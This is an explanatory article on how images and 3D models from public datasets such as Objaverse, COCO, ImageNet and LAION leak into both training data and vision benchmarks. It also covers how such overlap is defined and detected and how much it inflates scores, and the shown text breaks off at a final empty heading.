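# Data leakage in benchmarks built from public image and 3D model datasets

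## How public images and 3D models end up in both tests and training data

Data leakage, or contamination, is the presence of test material in a machine-learning model's training data. A test is supposed to measure how a model performs on new material. If the material is not new, part of the score may come from memorization. In computer vision, leakage occurs because researchers draw their training data and tests from the same public collections of photographs and 3D models, so the same picture or object can end up in both by accident.

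A benchmark is a standard set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Each test item in a vision benchmark has a stimulus (the image, rendered view, 3D shape or scene that the AI model receives), a question about it and a correct answer. The source dataset is the public collection that supplied the stimuli. In 3D work, this collection often consists of assets, each of which is a single 3D model file. Software can render any number of images from one asset by moving the camera or changing the light.

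Many of the models under test are vision-language models (VLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models. VLMs take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers usually train them in two stages, and test material can enter the training data at either stage. Pretraining uses a very large, loosely labelled collection, typically web images paired with the text that appeared next to them. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of examples closer to the intended use, such as questions about images together with good answers.

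### One chair, twice

Suppose a designer makes a 3D model of an office chair and uploads it to Sketchfab, a model-sharing site, with a name, a few tags and a Creative Commons licence. Each later step in this hypothetical example matches a documented case.

Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) collected such uploads for *Objaverse* through Sketchfab's public interface. They kept models whose licence allows redistribution and dropped those the site had restricted for adult or objectionable content. Each file came with the uploader's name for the object, a description, tags and a thumbnail. The chair is now one of more than 800,000 objects that anyone can download.

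*Zero-1-to-3* (2023) trained a model to take one picture of an object and generate a view of it from another angle. The researchers rendered each Objaverse object from 12 random camera positions and trained the model on pairs of these images. *OpenShape* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also used 12 rendered images per shape, from fixed positions spread evenly around it, to train a model to connect shapes with words. The text came from the uploader's name for the object (unless GPT-4 classified it as uninformative), captions from two captioning programs, and the captions of similar-looking pictures on the web.

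Some years later, another team needs furniture for a test. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a pipeline the team could use. A VLM writes descriptions of the objects a scene requires, a search module fetches matching assets from repositories such as Objaverse, and a simulator arranges them. Since the simulator records the position and outline of every object, the pipeline can also produce questions about the layout, with exact answers. The benchmark mainly tests robot-control models on tasks like packing a fast-food order, but the same procedure would work for a furnished room. It would place the chair beside a table, render it from a thirteenth angle and generate a question about which of the two is nearer to the camera. A model trained on the first twelve images would already have processed the chair, even though the thirteenth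 image and the question are new.

It is not unusual to use a public dataset for both training and testing. In their first Objaverse paper, Deitke and colleagues trained 3D generators on some of the dataset's objects and rendered objects from random orientations to test whether image classifiers still recognised them.

### The collections

The same few collections recur in research on leakage. The figures for the five image collections below come from *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025). Most of the figures for 3D objects come from the Objaverse paper and its successor, *Objaverse-XL* (Deitke, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

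| Collection | Size | Origin | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images | The web; validation and test images from Flickr | Pretraining; tests of image classification |
| COCO (2017 version) | 118,000 training, 5,000 validation and about 40,000 test images, plus 123,000 unlabelled | Flickr | Training and tests for object detection and captioning |
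| OpenImages (version 4) | About 2 million images | Flickr | Pretraining; tests of classification and detection |
| Flickr30k | 31,783 images with captions | Flickr | Tests of matching images to text |
| LAION-400M | About 407 million images with web text | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | Pretraining |
| ShapeNet | 51,000 models in 55 categories in the usual subset; 3 million in full | Models made in SketchUp, a simple design program | Training and tests for 3D shape models |
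| ModelNet40 | 12,311 models in 40 categories | Untextured computer-aided design files | Tests of shape classification |
| Objaverse | 818,000 objects | Sketchfab | Training; supply of assets for tests |
| Objaverse-LVIS | 46,832 objects in 1,156 categories | Labelled subset of Objaverse | Tests of shape classification |
| Objaverse-XL | 10.2 million objects | GitHub, Thingiverse, Sketchfab, Polycam, Smithsonian Institution | Training |
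| ScanNet++ | 460 indoor scenes at its first release | Laser scans and photographs of real rooms | Scene reconstruction; supply of scenes for tests |

The roles in the last column are conventions that people don't always follow. For example, some papers report results on COCO's validation images, while others add those images to the training data to improve performance. Two teams working independently can also pick the same photograph, because four of the five image collections draw at least partly on Flickr.

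The 3D dataset Objaverse-XL includes all of Objaverse, which in turn includes Objaverse-LVIS, a standard test set. A developer who trains on all of Objaverse-XL has therefore trained on the test objects, unless someone removed them first. Objaverse-LVIS is attractive as a test because of its labels. Sketchfab sorts its models into only 18 broad categories, so Deitke and colleagues selected up to 500 candidates for each of the finer LVIS categories, about 250,000 objects in all, and had crowdworkers check them.

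Objaverse-XL's makers removed some 23 million duplicate files by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from a file's contents. This method finds only exact copies. If a second user had downloaded the chair, saved it in another format and put it on GitHub, the new file's hash would differ and both copies would stay in the dataset.

### Why benchmark authors reuse them

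The biggest attraction of public datasets is probably the labels that come with them. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) tests whether VLMs can tell how far an object has turned between two pictures. Its images come from Amazon Berkeley Objects, a public collection of product models that includes turntable sequences with 72 views of each product, 5 degrees apart. Counting the frames between two views gives the exact angle, without an annotator or measurement error. The team started with 100 of these products, kept the 73 whose orientation is clear to the eye and made 2,109 test items from them.

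Datasets of scanned rooms provide even more data. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial prediction, uses 134 scenes from ScanNet and 48 from ScanNet++. Each scene comes with photographs, the camera position for every photograph, depth maps, a reconstructed 3D surface and a label for each object. *SpaceCast-Bench* computes the correct answers from that geometry. It required no new scans, though ten people still had to check that the questions were clear and answerable.

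Public 3D models also make large tests practical to build. For *MultiView-Bench*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2026) took tables, chairs and airplanes from the public collection 3DCoMPaT++, placed them at random in the 3D program Blender and used the program's coordinates to determine the answers. They describe the supply of items from such a pipeline as essentially unlimited. Deitke and colleagues similarly argued that testing so many kinds of object from arbitrary angles would not be feasible in the real world.

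Licences matter because other researchers need the material to repeat a test, which is one reason Objaverse consists of Creative Commons models. Reusing public datasets also makes results comparable. Liu and colleagues could compare OpenShape's 85.3% on ModelNet40 with earlier systems' results only because those systems had been tested on the same shapes. A benchmark of new objects has no earlier results for comparison. This advantage of reuse grows as a dataset ages, but presumably so does the number of training sets that contain it.

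### Two spatial benchmarks of 2026

*Causal Spatial* (2026) introduces CausalSpatial, a benchmark that tests whether a VLM can predict what would happen if an object in a picture moved: whether it would hit something, hide something or fit into a container, and where it would travel. The researchers took assets in more than 50 object categories from public platforms such as CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models. They retouched the textures, arranged the objects in Blender and simulated the motion with a physics engine. The first frame of each simulation is the test image, and the simulated outcome, verified by three people, is the correct answer. The researchers use the model files only for rendering and do not redistribute them.

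CausalSpatial also has a real-world subset, which pairs photographs from public datasets, including COCO, with new questions written by hand. The synthetic part uses existing assets to make new images, but the real-world part reuses existing images, so a model trained on COCO may have already processed those exact photographs. The paper's "shortcut and leakage analysis" uses "leakage" in a different sense. It tests whether models can guess the answer when either the image or the question is removed.

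In *SpatialProbe*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) study whether VLMs form an internal 3D representation of a scene. They built their scenes in a simulator so that they could control position, orientation and shape and know the exact answer to each question. Their 7,556 diagnostic questions use 256 objects in nine categories from PartNet-Mobility, a public collection of objects with movable parts, plus custom polycubes, which are solids made of joined cubes. They trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the models' internal states, and kept the objects used to train the probes out of the test questions. That is good practice for the probes, but the researchers had no control over the data the 18 open VLMs had already learned from. Those models are less likely to have seen the custom polycubes than the PartNet-Mobility objects, which anyone could have downloaded for training.

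### The routes into training

The widest route is the web crawl, in which a program goes through web pages and saves what it finds, as was done to build LAION. Many benchmarks are on public web pages, as Ramos and colleagues point out, and so are the Flickr photographs used in several of them. A crawl can therefore pick up a test image from the benchmark's own site, from Flickr or from a blog that reposted it. 3D models are collected in the same way. Objaverse-XL indexed 37 million 3D files on GitHub, where researchers also publish their own data. Outsiders can search an open crawl for test images, but not a company's private one. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION using numerical image descriptions that its makers had already published.

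Developers also assemble training mixtures by hand from datasets they know. *FineVision* (2025) merges more than 200 public sources into one open training set for VLMs. It screens the images against benchmarks but warns that some overlap may persist. Others can repeat the check because the training set is open.

Even a careful team can miss duplicates between training and test data. *LocateAnyMesh* (2026) describes a system for finding a given 3D object in a photograph. The researchers trained it on datasets including Google Scanned Objects, Amazon Berkeley Objects and Objaverse, and set certain objects aside for testing. When they compared the objects themselves instead of their identifiers, they found duplicates across training and test in all three of their simulated test suites, and they say the audit may have missed others. This probably happened because the same object can appear in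 these collections under more than one identifier.

Some datasets are also built from other datasets. TextCaps, a captioning dataset, adds new captions to a subset of OpenImages, so a developer who trains on OpenImages may include TextCaps pictures without choosing TextCaps. Benchmarks reuse material too. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that at least 6.6% of the questions in MathVista, a test of mathematical and visual reasoning, use images from the training sets of datasets that developers often include in fine-tuning. In 2.2% of the questions, both the image and the question are identical or highly similar. An outsider can trace this reuse as long as the documentation names the source datasets and they remain available.

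Images can also influence a model less visibly through its image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model to process. Many teams reuse an encoder from an earlier model. Liu and colleagues built OpenShape around the encoders of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP (OpenAI's model for matching images with text), and froze them, meaning that further training did not change them. Zero-1-to-3 similarly started from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The new model inherits what the earlier one learned from its images, but those images would not appear in the new team's list of training data. Whether they can be inspected depends on the earlier model. LAION, which was used to train Stable Diffusion, is open to search, whereas OpenAI has not released the images used to train the original CLIP.

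An entire benchmark can also end up in training data, because its creators post the images, questions and answers so that others can run the test, and a web crawl or training mixture can include them all. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a slower route, in which users submit test items to a deployed model and the developer later trains on user inputs. It also lists annotation guidelines as a risk, since they may contain worked examples with answers. An outsider can establish that a benchmark was public and from what date, but only the developer can check whether its crawler fetched the files or which conversations went into the next round of training.

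Some developers do not disclose their 3D training data. Deitke and colleagues note in the Objaverse-XL paper that Point-E and Shap-E, two systems that generate 3D objects from text, were trained on 3D models of undisclosed origin. Outsiders cannot compare a benchmark's assets with such training data, even if they have every asset in the benchmark.

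## The kinds of overlap between a test and its training data

Researchers use several definitions of leakage. If a model trained on twelve pictures of an office chair, a new picture of the same chair in the test counts as leakage under some definitions but not others.

### What leaked, where from and how close

Ramos and colleagues classify leakage along three dimensions, one of which is what leaked. In stimulus-only leakage (they call it "image-only"), the model trained on the test image but not on its label or caption. In full leakage, it trained on the image together with its label or caption.

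Overlap can also be within one dataset or between two. The same photograph may be in both the training and test parts of ImageNet, or a COCO test photograph may also be in LAION. The makers of a dataset can fix an overlap between its parts once, for everyone. An overlap between two datasets makes comparisons between models unfair, because it affects only the models trained on the second dataset.

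The last distinction is between hard leakage, where the copy is identical, and soft leakage, where it is nearly identical. A COCO test photograph that a web crawl saved with unrelated text would be stimulus-only, between-dataset, hard leakage.

To separate hard from soft leakage, Ramos and colleagues used CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which has a maximum of 1. They counted a pair as hard leakage from 0.98 upwards and as soft leakage from 0.95 to 0.98. They set these thresholds high to avoid false alarms. When they tested the method on photographs they had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered, the 0.95 threshold caught only 16% of the copies. Many of the soft-leaked pairs they found were different photographs that showed the same person or object in a different pose.

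Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched for images shared between the training and test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two classification benchmarks of 32-by-32-pixel images. An annotator sorted the candidate pairs into exact duplicates, near-duplicates (the same camera shot with different editing), very similar pictures and different pictures. They counted the first three groups as duplicates. They argue that a lightly edited test image is effectively part of the training data, because developers routinely train on shifted and recoloured versions of each picture.

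The amount of leakage found in a benchmark depends on how similar two images must be to count as overlapping. Barz and Denzler found duplicates for 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and mention another team's figure of 8%. *Datamodels* (2022) used a looser criterion, which also covers pictures that clearly come from the same scene, and most annotators saw leakage in roughly 10% of the test images. The search methods differed too, so the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. For satellite photographs, *Datamodels* did not use annotators and instead counted a training image and a test image as overlapping if the places they show were within a set number of miles of each other.

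### Four levels of overlap in 3D

These categories were designed for photographs. With 3D material, at least four levels of overlap are possible:

| Overlap | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| The same rendered picture | The test reuses one of the twelve training pictures of the chair | The whole image |
| A new view of the same asset | The test shows the chair from a thirteenth angle | The chair's shape and surface |
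| A different asset of nearly the same shape | Another user has uploaded the chair with new upholstery | The shape |
| A different object of the same category | The test shows another office chair | What office chairs usually look like |

An image search reliably finds only reused pictures. Comparing file identifiers also finds new views of the same asset, if the teams behind the test and the training data both recorded which files they rendered. Finding a copy with a new texture, such as the re-upholstered chair, requires comparing the shapes themselves. *MeshAnything V2* (2024), which describes a system that generates 3D meshes, reports that Objaverse contains meshes with identical shapes and different textures. It identified these by comparing the coordinates of the meshes' corner points and kept one of each. A copy rebuilt from a different set of points would probably escape this check.

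For some tasks, it is debatable whether the last level is ordinary learning, as most people would call it. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) studied networks meant to work out an object's full 3D shape from one picture. They divided ShapeNet at random within each of its 55 categories, with 70% of the shapes for training and 20% for testing. They also built a program that does no reconstruction and only returns the training shape that seems to fit the picture best. It outscored the reconstruction networks on average and had the best results in 30 of the 55 categories. The networks' results were statistically hard to tell apart from those of such simple recognition methods, so the researchers concluded that the networks were also mostly recognising objects rather than reconstructing them.

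*3D Reconstruction of Novel Object Shapes from Single Images* (2020) describes leakage as arising when test objects resemble training objects. On that view, a random split of ShapeNet leaks even if no file appears twice. The researchers instead tested their models on categories that were absent from training and on a separate collection of design files.

### Where leakage ends and learning begins

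One way to identify leakage is to compare a published test item with an imagined new one, made in the same way from material the model has never processed. If the training data would help equally with both, the model has learned something general. If it helps more with the published item, the difference inflates the score. By this standard, the random ShapeNet split doesn't leak, because the networks would do about as well on a newly designed chair of a common type. However, networks can score well on the split by recognizing shapes, even though it is supposed to measure reconstruction.

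This standard can miss contamination, however. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on reworded versions of half the items in several text and code benchmarks. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, but it did not rise on a related benchmark. The researchers call this "shallow generalization". Accuracy would also have risen on fresh MuSR items, so comparing scores with those items would not have revealed the problem. The evidence that the gain doesn't transfer to other benchmarks is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself, because the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark.

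Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. Their "soft contamination" refers to the same task in different words, whereas soft leakage refers to nearly identical images. In a control experiment, training on items that resembled the test items but were not duplicates barely changed the scores. Duplicates of this kind could presumably also arise for spatial benchmarks that a program generates from templates. A developer could render a million scenes, train a model to tell which of two objects is nearer in each, and raise its score on a similar benchmark without using any of that benchmark's assets.

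Two recent teams used different rules to identify training data that overlaps with tests. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data. The company removes a training example only if both its image and its text match a test item. By default, the images must have a similarity of at least 0.95, and the training example must contain at least 80% of the four-word sequences in the test item's question and answer. The team requires both matches because either one alone can mislead. Datasets often pair the same image with new questions, which the team considers legitimate training material, and a question like "What is the title of this chart?" appears with thousands of unrelated images. *FineVision* compares only the images and flags any training image that resembles one from 66 public test sets.

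Part of this disagreement is about which mistake is worse. A rule based on images alone discards useful training data, while the joint rule keeps images that may give a model an advantage on the test. A benchmark's creators lose nothing when a developer discards too much data, so they would probably prefer the stricter, image-only rule.

Joshi and colleagues did not apply the joint rule to most benchmarks about scenes and spatial relations, because they found no usable text to match. For those benchmarks they compared only the images and raised the threshold to at least 0.995. A picture of the chair from a new angle would almost certainly fall below that threshold and not be flagged.

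### How often the model trained on an item

A single copy among hundreds of millions of images may leave little trace, while a model could memorize an item that it met many times. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, therefore define a degree of contamination for each item:

degree = copies of the item in the training data × passes over the data

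If a training set contains three copies of an item and the developer makes two passes through the set, the degree is 6. Park and colleagues trained models on whole benchmarks for one to three passes, so the degree in their experiments is the number of passes. They assume that a higher degree makes memorization more likely, though not necessarily in proportion.

The definition counts only exact matches, so it suits a controlled experiment better than an audit of real training data. If a developer trains a model twice on the twelve pictures of the chair, the model processes the chair 24 times, but the degree for the thirteenth picture is zero. The degree is also zero for a test photograph that a crawler saved with a different caption, because the whole item has to match. The formula ignores both the size of the training set and the stage at which the copies appeared. Three exposures during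 a short fine-tuning run on 1,500 questions may well have a larger effect than three during pretraining on 400 million images.

### A new question about an old photograph

CausalSpatial pairs new questions with COCO photographs. If a model trained on COCO, this overlap is stimulus-only, between-dataset, hard leakage in Ramos and colleagues' terms. An image-only rule like FineVision's would treat the photographs as contaminated, while the joint rule of Joshi and colleagues would treat them as normal training data.

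Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take an intermediate position in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*. When a training image matches a test image, they ask GPT-4 whether the test answer follows from the training image's captions. If it does, they count the question and answer as contaminated too, even if the model never trained on that question.

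The captions of an old photograph may already answer a new question about it. Every COCO photograph comes with five captions, which might well mention that a woman is holding an umbrella. A question about what she is holding would then be new only in its wording. The captions are much less likely to reveal what would happen if a cup slid to the left, which is closer to the questions in CausalSpatial. A search for matching four-word sequences could miss the overlap in the umbrella example, because a caption can give away an answer without using the words of the test.

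### A new view of a known mesh

*LocateAnyMesh* reports a score on YCB-V, a dataset of photographs showing 21 objects. Its system had been trained on all 21 objects, but not on the test photographs. The paper therefore presents the score as a result on new pictures of known objects, and relies on three other datasets for evidence about unseen objects.

Whether an overlap counts as leakage depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. A factory robot that has to find the same 21 parts every day should train on those parts, so a benchmark for that task can include them in both the training and test data. The same overlap would be leakage in a benchmark meant to test unfamiliar objects.

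Having trained on an asset probably helps more with spatial questions whose answers depend closely on the asset itself. Whether a chair or a table is nearer to the camera depends on their arrangement in the room, which is new. But how far an object has turned between two pictures depends on what it looks like from each side, so a model that had trained on all 72 turntable views of a product from Amazon Berkeley Objects could have a real advantage.

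### A known image with a conflicting label

Leakage can lower scores as well as raise them. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images with an identical copy in the training set, and 778 of those copies have a different label from the validation image. A network that has memorized the training label will therefore get the validation image wrong. On these 778 images, two standard networks were right only about 30% of the time, compared with more than 80% on the whole validation set.

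Images whose test and training labels conflict are clearer to treat as a separate case from full leakage, which normally means that the model has trained on the correct answer. Ramos and colleagues discuss them as full leakage because the network trained on image and label together. The test label could be the wrong one, however, or the picture could show two objects and fit both labels.

Leakage is an overlap between the training and test data, and inflation is the increase in score that it can cause. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, measures inflation as a model's accuracy on the official test set minus its accuracy on the same set without the duplicated images. A clearly positive difference means that the duplicates inflated the score, and a difference close to zero means that they did not. The researchers warn that people routinely misread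 a difference close to zero as evidence that the benchmark was sound. The duplicates are still in the test set, and another model might memorize more of them.

### A new video that starts from a public image

*RoboGaze* (2026) describes a system that uses a VLM to find errors in computer-generated videos of robots, such as a hand passing through a cup. Its benchmark has 914 clips from five video generators, which made each clip from an instruction and a starting image from a public dataset. Each clip is therefore mostly new, but its opening frame may closely match an image that the tested VLM trained on.

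The researchers argue that ordinary leakage is impossible here. They generated every clip for this project and had published none of them, so no tested model could have trained on one. The correct answers are also new because they describe errors found only in these clips.

The researchers concede that two weaker forms of leakage are possible. First, a VLM might recognise the starting scene or the wording of the instruction, because both come from public data. They think this could help it describe what the robot is attempting but not tell whether the attempt went wrong. Second, future models may learn the vocabulary of the 30 error types and the annotation guide in training, because the researchers are releasing both with the benchmark. They record the exact version of each tested model so that others can check both possibilities.

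The main argument is convincing for the models in the paper, but the reasoning about starting images is slightly incomplete. If a public dataset also contains the real recording that followed the image, a model trained on it may have learned what success looks like in that scene, which could make deviations easier to detect. The advantage is probably small, but it is relevant to judging whether the attempt went wrong.

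The researchers also point to 160 clips that they generated after all the tested models had been released. The models can't have trained on these clips, but they may have trained on the starting images, which were already public. RoboGaze's lead over the strongest competing method was largest on these clips, and the researchers conclude that leakage from the public starting material doesn't explain their result. This conclusion is reasonable for the comparison between the two methods, but the evidence is weaker for the VLMs' absolute scores, because both methods used the same VLMs and any leakage could have raised both methods' scores. Once the clips and answers are public, later models could also train on them.

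### Other causes of high scores

A model can answer some questions without the image, such as what colour a banana is. The usual check is to remove the images and see how much of the score remains, but the result can be hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues cite a VLM, Sphinx-X-MoE, that scored 43.6% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, without being given the images. The language model inside it scored only 17.9%. If the questions were merely easy to guess, the language model should have scored well too, so the gap suggests that the questions were in the VLM's later training data. *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) also treats the result as a sign of potential contamination. However, most MMMU questions have about four answer options, so 17.9% is below what random guessing would achieve, and some of the improvement may come from learning to answer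 in the expected format. MMStar, another benchmark, avoids much of this difficulty by excluding questions that don't require the image and questions that appeared to have leaked.

A shared style can also raise scores. A model trained on objects rendered in Blender against a plain background may do better on a test with the same look, even if the two have no object in common. A shared style can also produce false matches in a search for duplicates. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) compared test images with 1.85 million medical images and flagged the closest matches. The researchers warn that such a search flags scans of different patients from the same angle as readily as true duplicates, so they also inspected the flagged pairs by eye. Removing duplicates does not remove a shared style. Detecting its effect requires a test from another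 source. The brain-tumour study includes one, drawn from an outside collection after the researchers removed every image that was also in the training data.

Finally, researchers can tune their models to a public test set without training on it, by trying many versions, checking each on the same test and keeping the best. Suppose a team tests 100 models on the same 1,000 questions, and each model has a true accuracy of 50%. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 54% by chance alone. The real effect would be smaller because similar models tend to make similar errors. An audit of the training data would not detect this kind of tuning, and removing duplicates would not help much because most of the old questions would remain. Barz and Denzler replaced only the duplicated images in CIFAR's test sets, while Recht and colleagues collected a completely new test set for CIFAR-10.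 Researchers need a new set like that to measure how much of a score comes from repeated tuning.

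## How much image benchmarks overlap with training data, and what it does to scores

Anyone can search a public training set for test images, but the main difficulty is its size. Comparing ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with the 407 million images in LAION-400M means checking about 20 trillion pairs. Comparing them pixel by pixel would be slow and would miss cropped or resized copies, so researchers compare short numerical descriptions of the images instead.

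### How the search works

Ramos and colleagues followed a procedure that is now common:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns every training and test image into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. Images with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. A search program finds the training vectors closest to each test vector (its nearest neighbours). In a small collection, the program can check every vector. For large ones, the team used Faiss, a search library that builds an index so that it can skip most of the comparisons.
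3. The program calculates the cosine similarity of each close pair and applies the two thresholds, 0.98 for hard and 0.95 for soft leakage.

Small technical details can change the result. LAION's published vectors did not quite match those from OpenAI's own code, so the team had to resize the test images differently before encoding them. A single index for all of LAION also gave poor results, so they built a separate one for each million images. Without these fixes, they would probably have missed many matches.

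They chose the encoder by altering 5,000 photographs from Flickr30k and checking whether each altered copy's nearest neighbour among all 31,783 photographs was the original. CLIP performed well on crops, horizontal flips, noise and resizing. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, did better on colour changes but worse on crops and rotations, which the team found to be the most common changes when images move between datasets. However, a copy can be the nearest neighbour and still fall below the threshold. The 0.98 threshold caught only 8% of the altered copies, half as many as the 0.95 threshold.

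Perceptual hashing is an older method that takes less computation. It shrinks a picture to a tiny grey version and turns the coarse pattern of light and dark into a short code. Two pictures match if their codes differ in only a few places. Unlike the file hashes that Objaverse-XL's makers used, this code usually changes little when someone saves the picture in another format or size. Cropping or flipping the picture moves the pattern and changes the code, so the match is easily missed. But perceptual hashing is less likely than CLIP to confuse two different photographs of the same subject, because CLIP was trained to recognise what a picture shows. OpenCLIP's developers used a perceptual hash to compare LAION-400M with their test datasets and, according to Ramos and colleagues, estimated leakage of 1% to 5%.

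A third option is an encoder trained to recognise altered copies. *FineVision* used one with a similarity threshold of 0.95, and *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a Vietnamese image-text model, used one from the same family with a threshold of 0.8. *Training CLIP models on Data from Scientific Papers* (2023) used a different copy-detection model with a threshold of 0.604169. These thresholds cannot be compared directly, because each encoder distributes its similarity scores differently.

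Duplicate counts can differ widely even when the encoders are both versions of CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for only 70 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, while Ramos and colleagues found matches for 2,281. Both used a nominal threshold of 0.95. Mayilvahanan's team had only 377 million of LAION's images, because many links had broken, but that can't account for a 33-fold difference. The different encoders probably explain more of it. The two teams' counts were much closer for the overlap between ImageNet's own training and validation sets, at 1,336 and 1,680 images.

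### Why a tiny error rate is not enough

At the 0.95 threshold, Ramos and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of at most 2.08 in 10 million. This sounds negligible, but it is a rate per pair of images. Their experiment compared 5,000 photographs with 31,783 others, or about 159 million pairs, so the rate corresponds to some 33 false matches. In LAION, each test image has 407 million possible partners:

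407,000,000 × 2.08 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 85 false matches per test image

If that false-match rate applied to LAION, practically every test image would appear to have leaked. The search flagged fewer than 5% of ImageNet's images, so the rate must be far lower for most images. One likely reason the experiment's rate was higher is that Flickr30k contains photographs of the same people taken moments apart, which the experiment counts as false matches. False matches are also concentrated in generic images. A black frame or a standard product photograph may match thousands of images, while an unusual scene matches none.

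The false-match rate per pair therefore doesn't show how many of the flagged test images are real copies. To keep the chance of a false match below 1% per test image, the rate per pair must be below about 1 in 40 billion, assuming errors are independent. An experiment with 159 million pairs is too small to confirm a rate that low.

A better approach is to set the threshold per image. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* took 5,000 images from a medical collection, found each one's nearest neighbour among the other 1.85 million, and chose the threshold that only 1% of the 5,000 passed. As a check, the same search was run on 2,000 paintings and found no matches. In VQA-RAD, a set of radiology images from another source, 0.9% of images matched with one encoder and 4.9% with another.

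In the medical benchmark SLAKE, the two encoders flagged 4 images (4.2%) and 19 images (19.8%). The researchers inspected all 20 distinct flagged images and found at most one true duplicate. Chest X-rays of different patients look so alike that a threshold suited to the whole collection was too loose for them.

### How much overlap the audits found

Ramos and colleagues found matches in LAION for 10.67% of the test images in OpenImages, 9.60% in its subset TextCaps, 4.64% in ImageNet, 4.59% in COCO and 1.81% in Flickr30k. Most matches were near-identical, and identical images made up about 3% at most. These figures could be too high or too low because the search confuses some similar photographs and misses most altered copies.

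Smaller collections overlap too. About 1.5% of COCO's test and validation images have an identical copy in the OpenImages training set, and ImageNet's training set contains identical copies of images from every benchmark compared with it.

Yang and colleagues reported far higher rates in 2024. They compared three VLM benchmarks (SEEDBench, MMBench and MME) with three training collections: a 100-million-image subset of LAION, the captioning dataset CC3M, and COCO's captioned images. In the worst case, 84.46% of a benchmark's images had a match. When they also required that the answer follow from the matching image's captions, the highest rate was 33.13%.

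Part of the difference comes from the threshold. Yang and colleagues counted any pair with a similarity above 0.9, a threshold they chose after pilot experiments suggested that such pairs look very similar. They give no false-positive rate. Many pairs above 0.95 in the other audit were different photographs, so a threshold of 0.9 must include more of them, especially in a search through 100 million images.

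The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. ImageNet and COCO are original collections, and a web crawl picks up their images by accident. SEEDBench and MME are newer and reuse existing images. SEEDBench draws on CC3M, and MME takes many of its pictures from COCO. Comparing such a benchmark with its source dataset should find a match for nearly every image taken from that source. The highest overlap rates are therefore a poor guide to how much of a typical benchmark a web crawl contains, but they are realistic for a model trained on the benchmark's source.

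Some teams report how much of the training data overlaps with tests, rather than how much of each test has leaked. *FineVision* flagged 1.02% of its training images, and *20/20 Vision Language Models* reports that DatologyAI's procedure removed 0.19% of training documents. Such figures can be tiny even when a whole benchmark has leaked. If all 5,000 COCO 2017 validation images were in LAION, they would make up about 0.001% of it.

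### From leaked images to inflated scores

Ramos and colleagues measured the effect on scores by testing OpenCLIP, a model trained on LAION, on ImageNet's validation images. The model had not been trained on ImageNet's labels and chose the category name that best fitted each picture. It was right on 67.65% of the 2,281 images with a match in LAION and on 53.54% of the others, a gap of 14.11 points. Its accuracy on all the images was 54.18%.

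The effect on the overall score follows from a weighted average. If *s* is the leaked share of the test, then:

overall score = *s* × accuracy on leaked images + (1 − *s*) × accuracy on clean images

Subtracting the accuracy on clean images from both sides gives:

inflation = *s* × (accuracy on leaked images − accuracy on clean images)

Here *s* is 2,281 ÷ 50,000, or 4.56%, and 4.56% × 14.11 gives 0.64 points, the difference between 54.18% and 53.54%. The large gap changes the total only slightly because it applies to a small share of the images, but 0.64 points could still change the order of two closely matched models.

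A second experiment tested how often OpenCLIP ranked the correct caption for a Flickr30k photograph first among 31,783 captions. It did so for 45.55% of photographs with an identical copy in LAION and 36.00% of those without. For near-identical matches, the figures were 34.90% and 33.05%, a difference well within the variation between repeated samples. The results for identical copies also varied less from sample to sample, which the researchers attribute to the model's familiarity with the images. A simpler explanation is that the paper's rates imply only about 230 such photographs in Flickr30k, so repeated samples of 200 contained mostly the same ones.

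The formula gives a negative inflation when leakage lowers a score. This happened on ImageNet, where accuracy was only about 30% on images with conflicting labels. Removing the validation images that have an identical copy in the training set raises ResNet50's score from 80.37% to 81.18%, so its inflation is −0.81 points. Where the labels agreed, ResNet50 and a larger network correctly classified all 11 identical images and about 95% of the 812 images with any match. Memorization is a natural explanation for the difference, but images with conflicting labels are probably also harder for any network.

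### What earlier audits found

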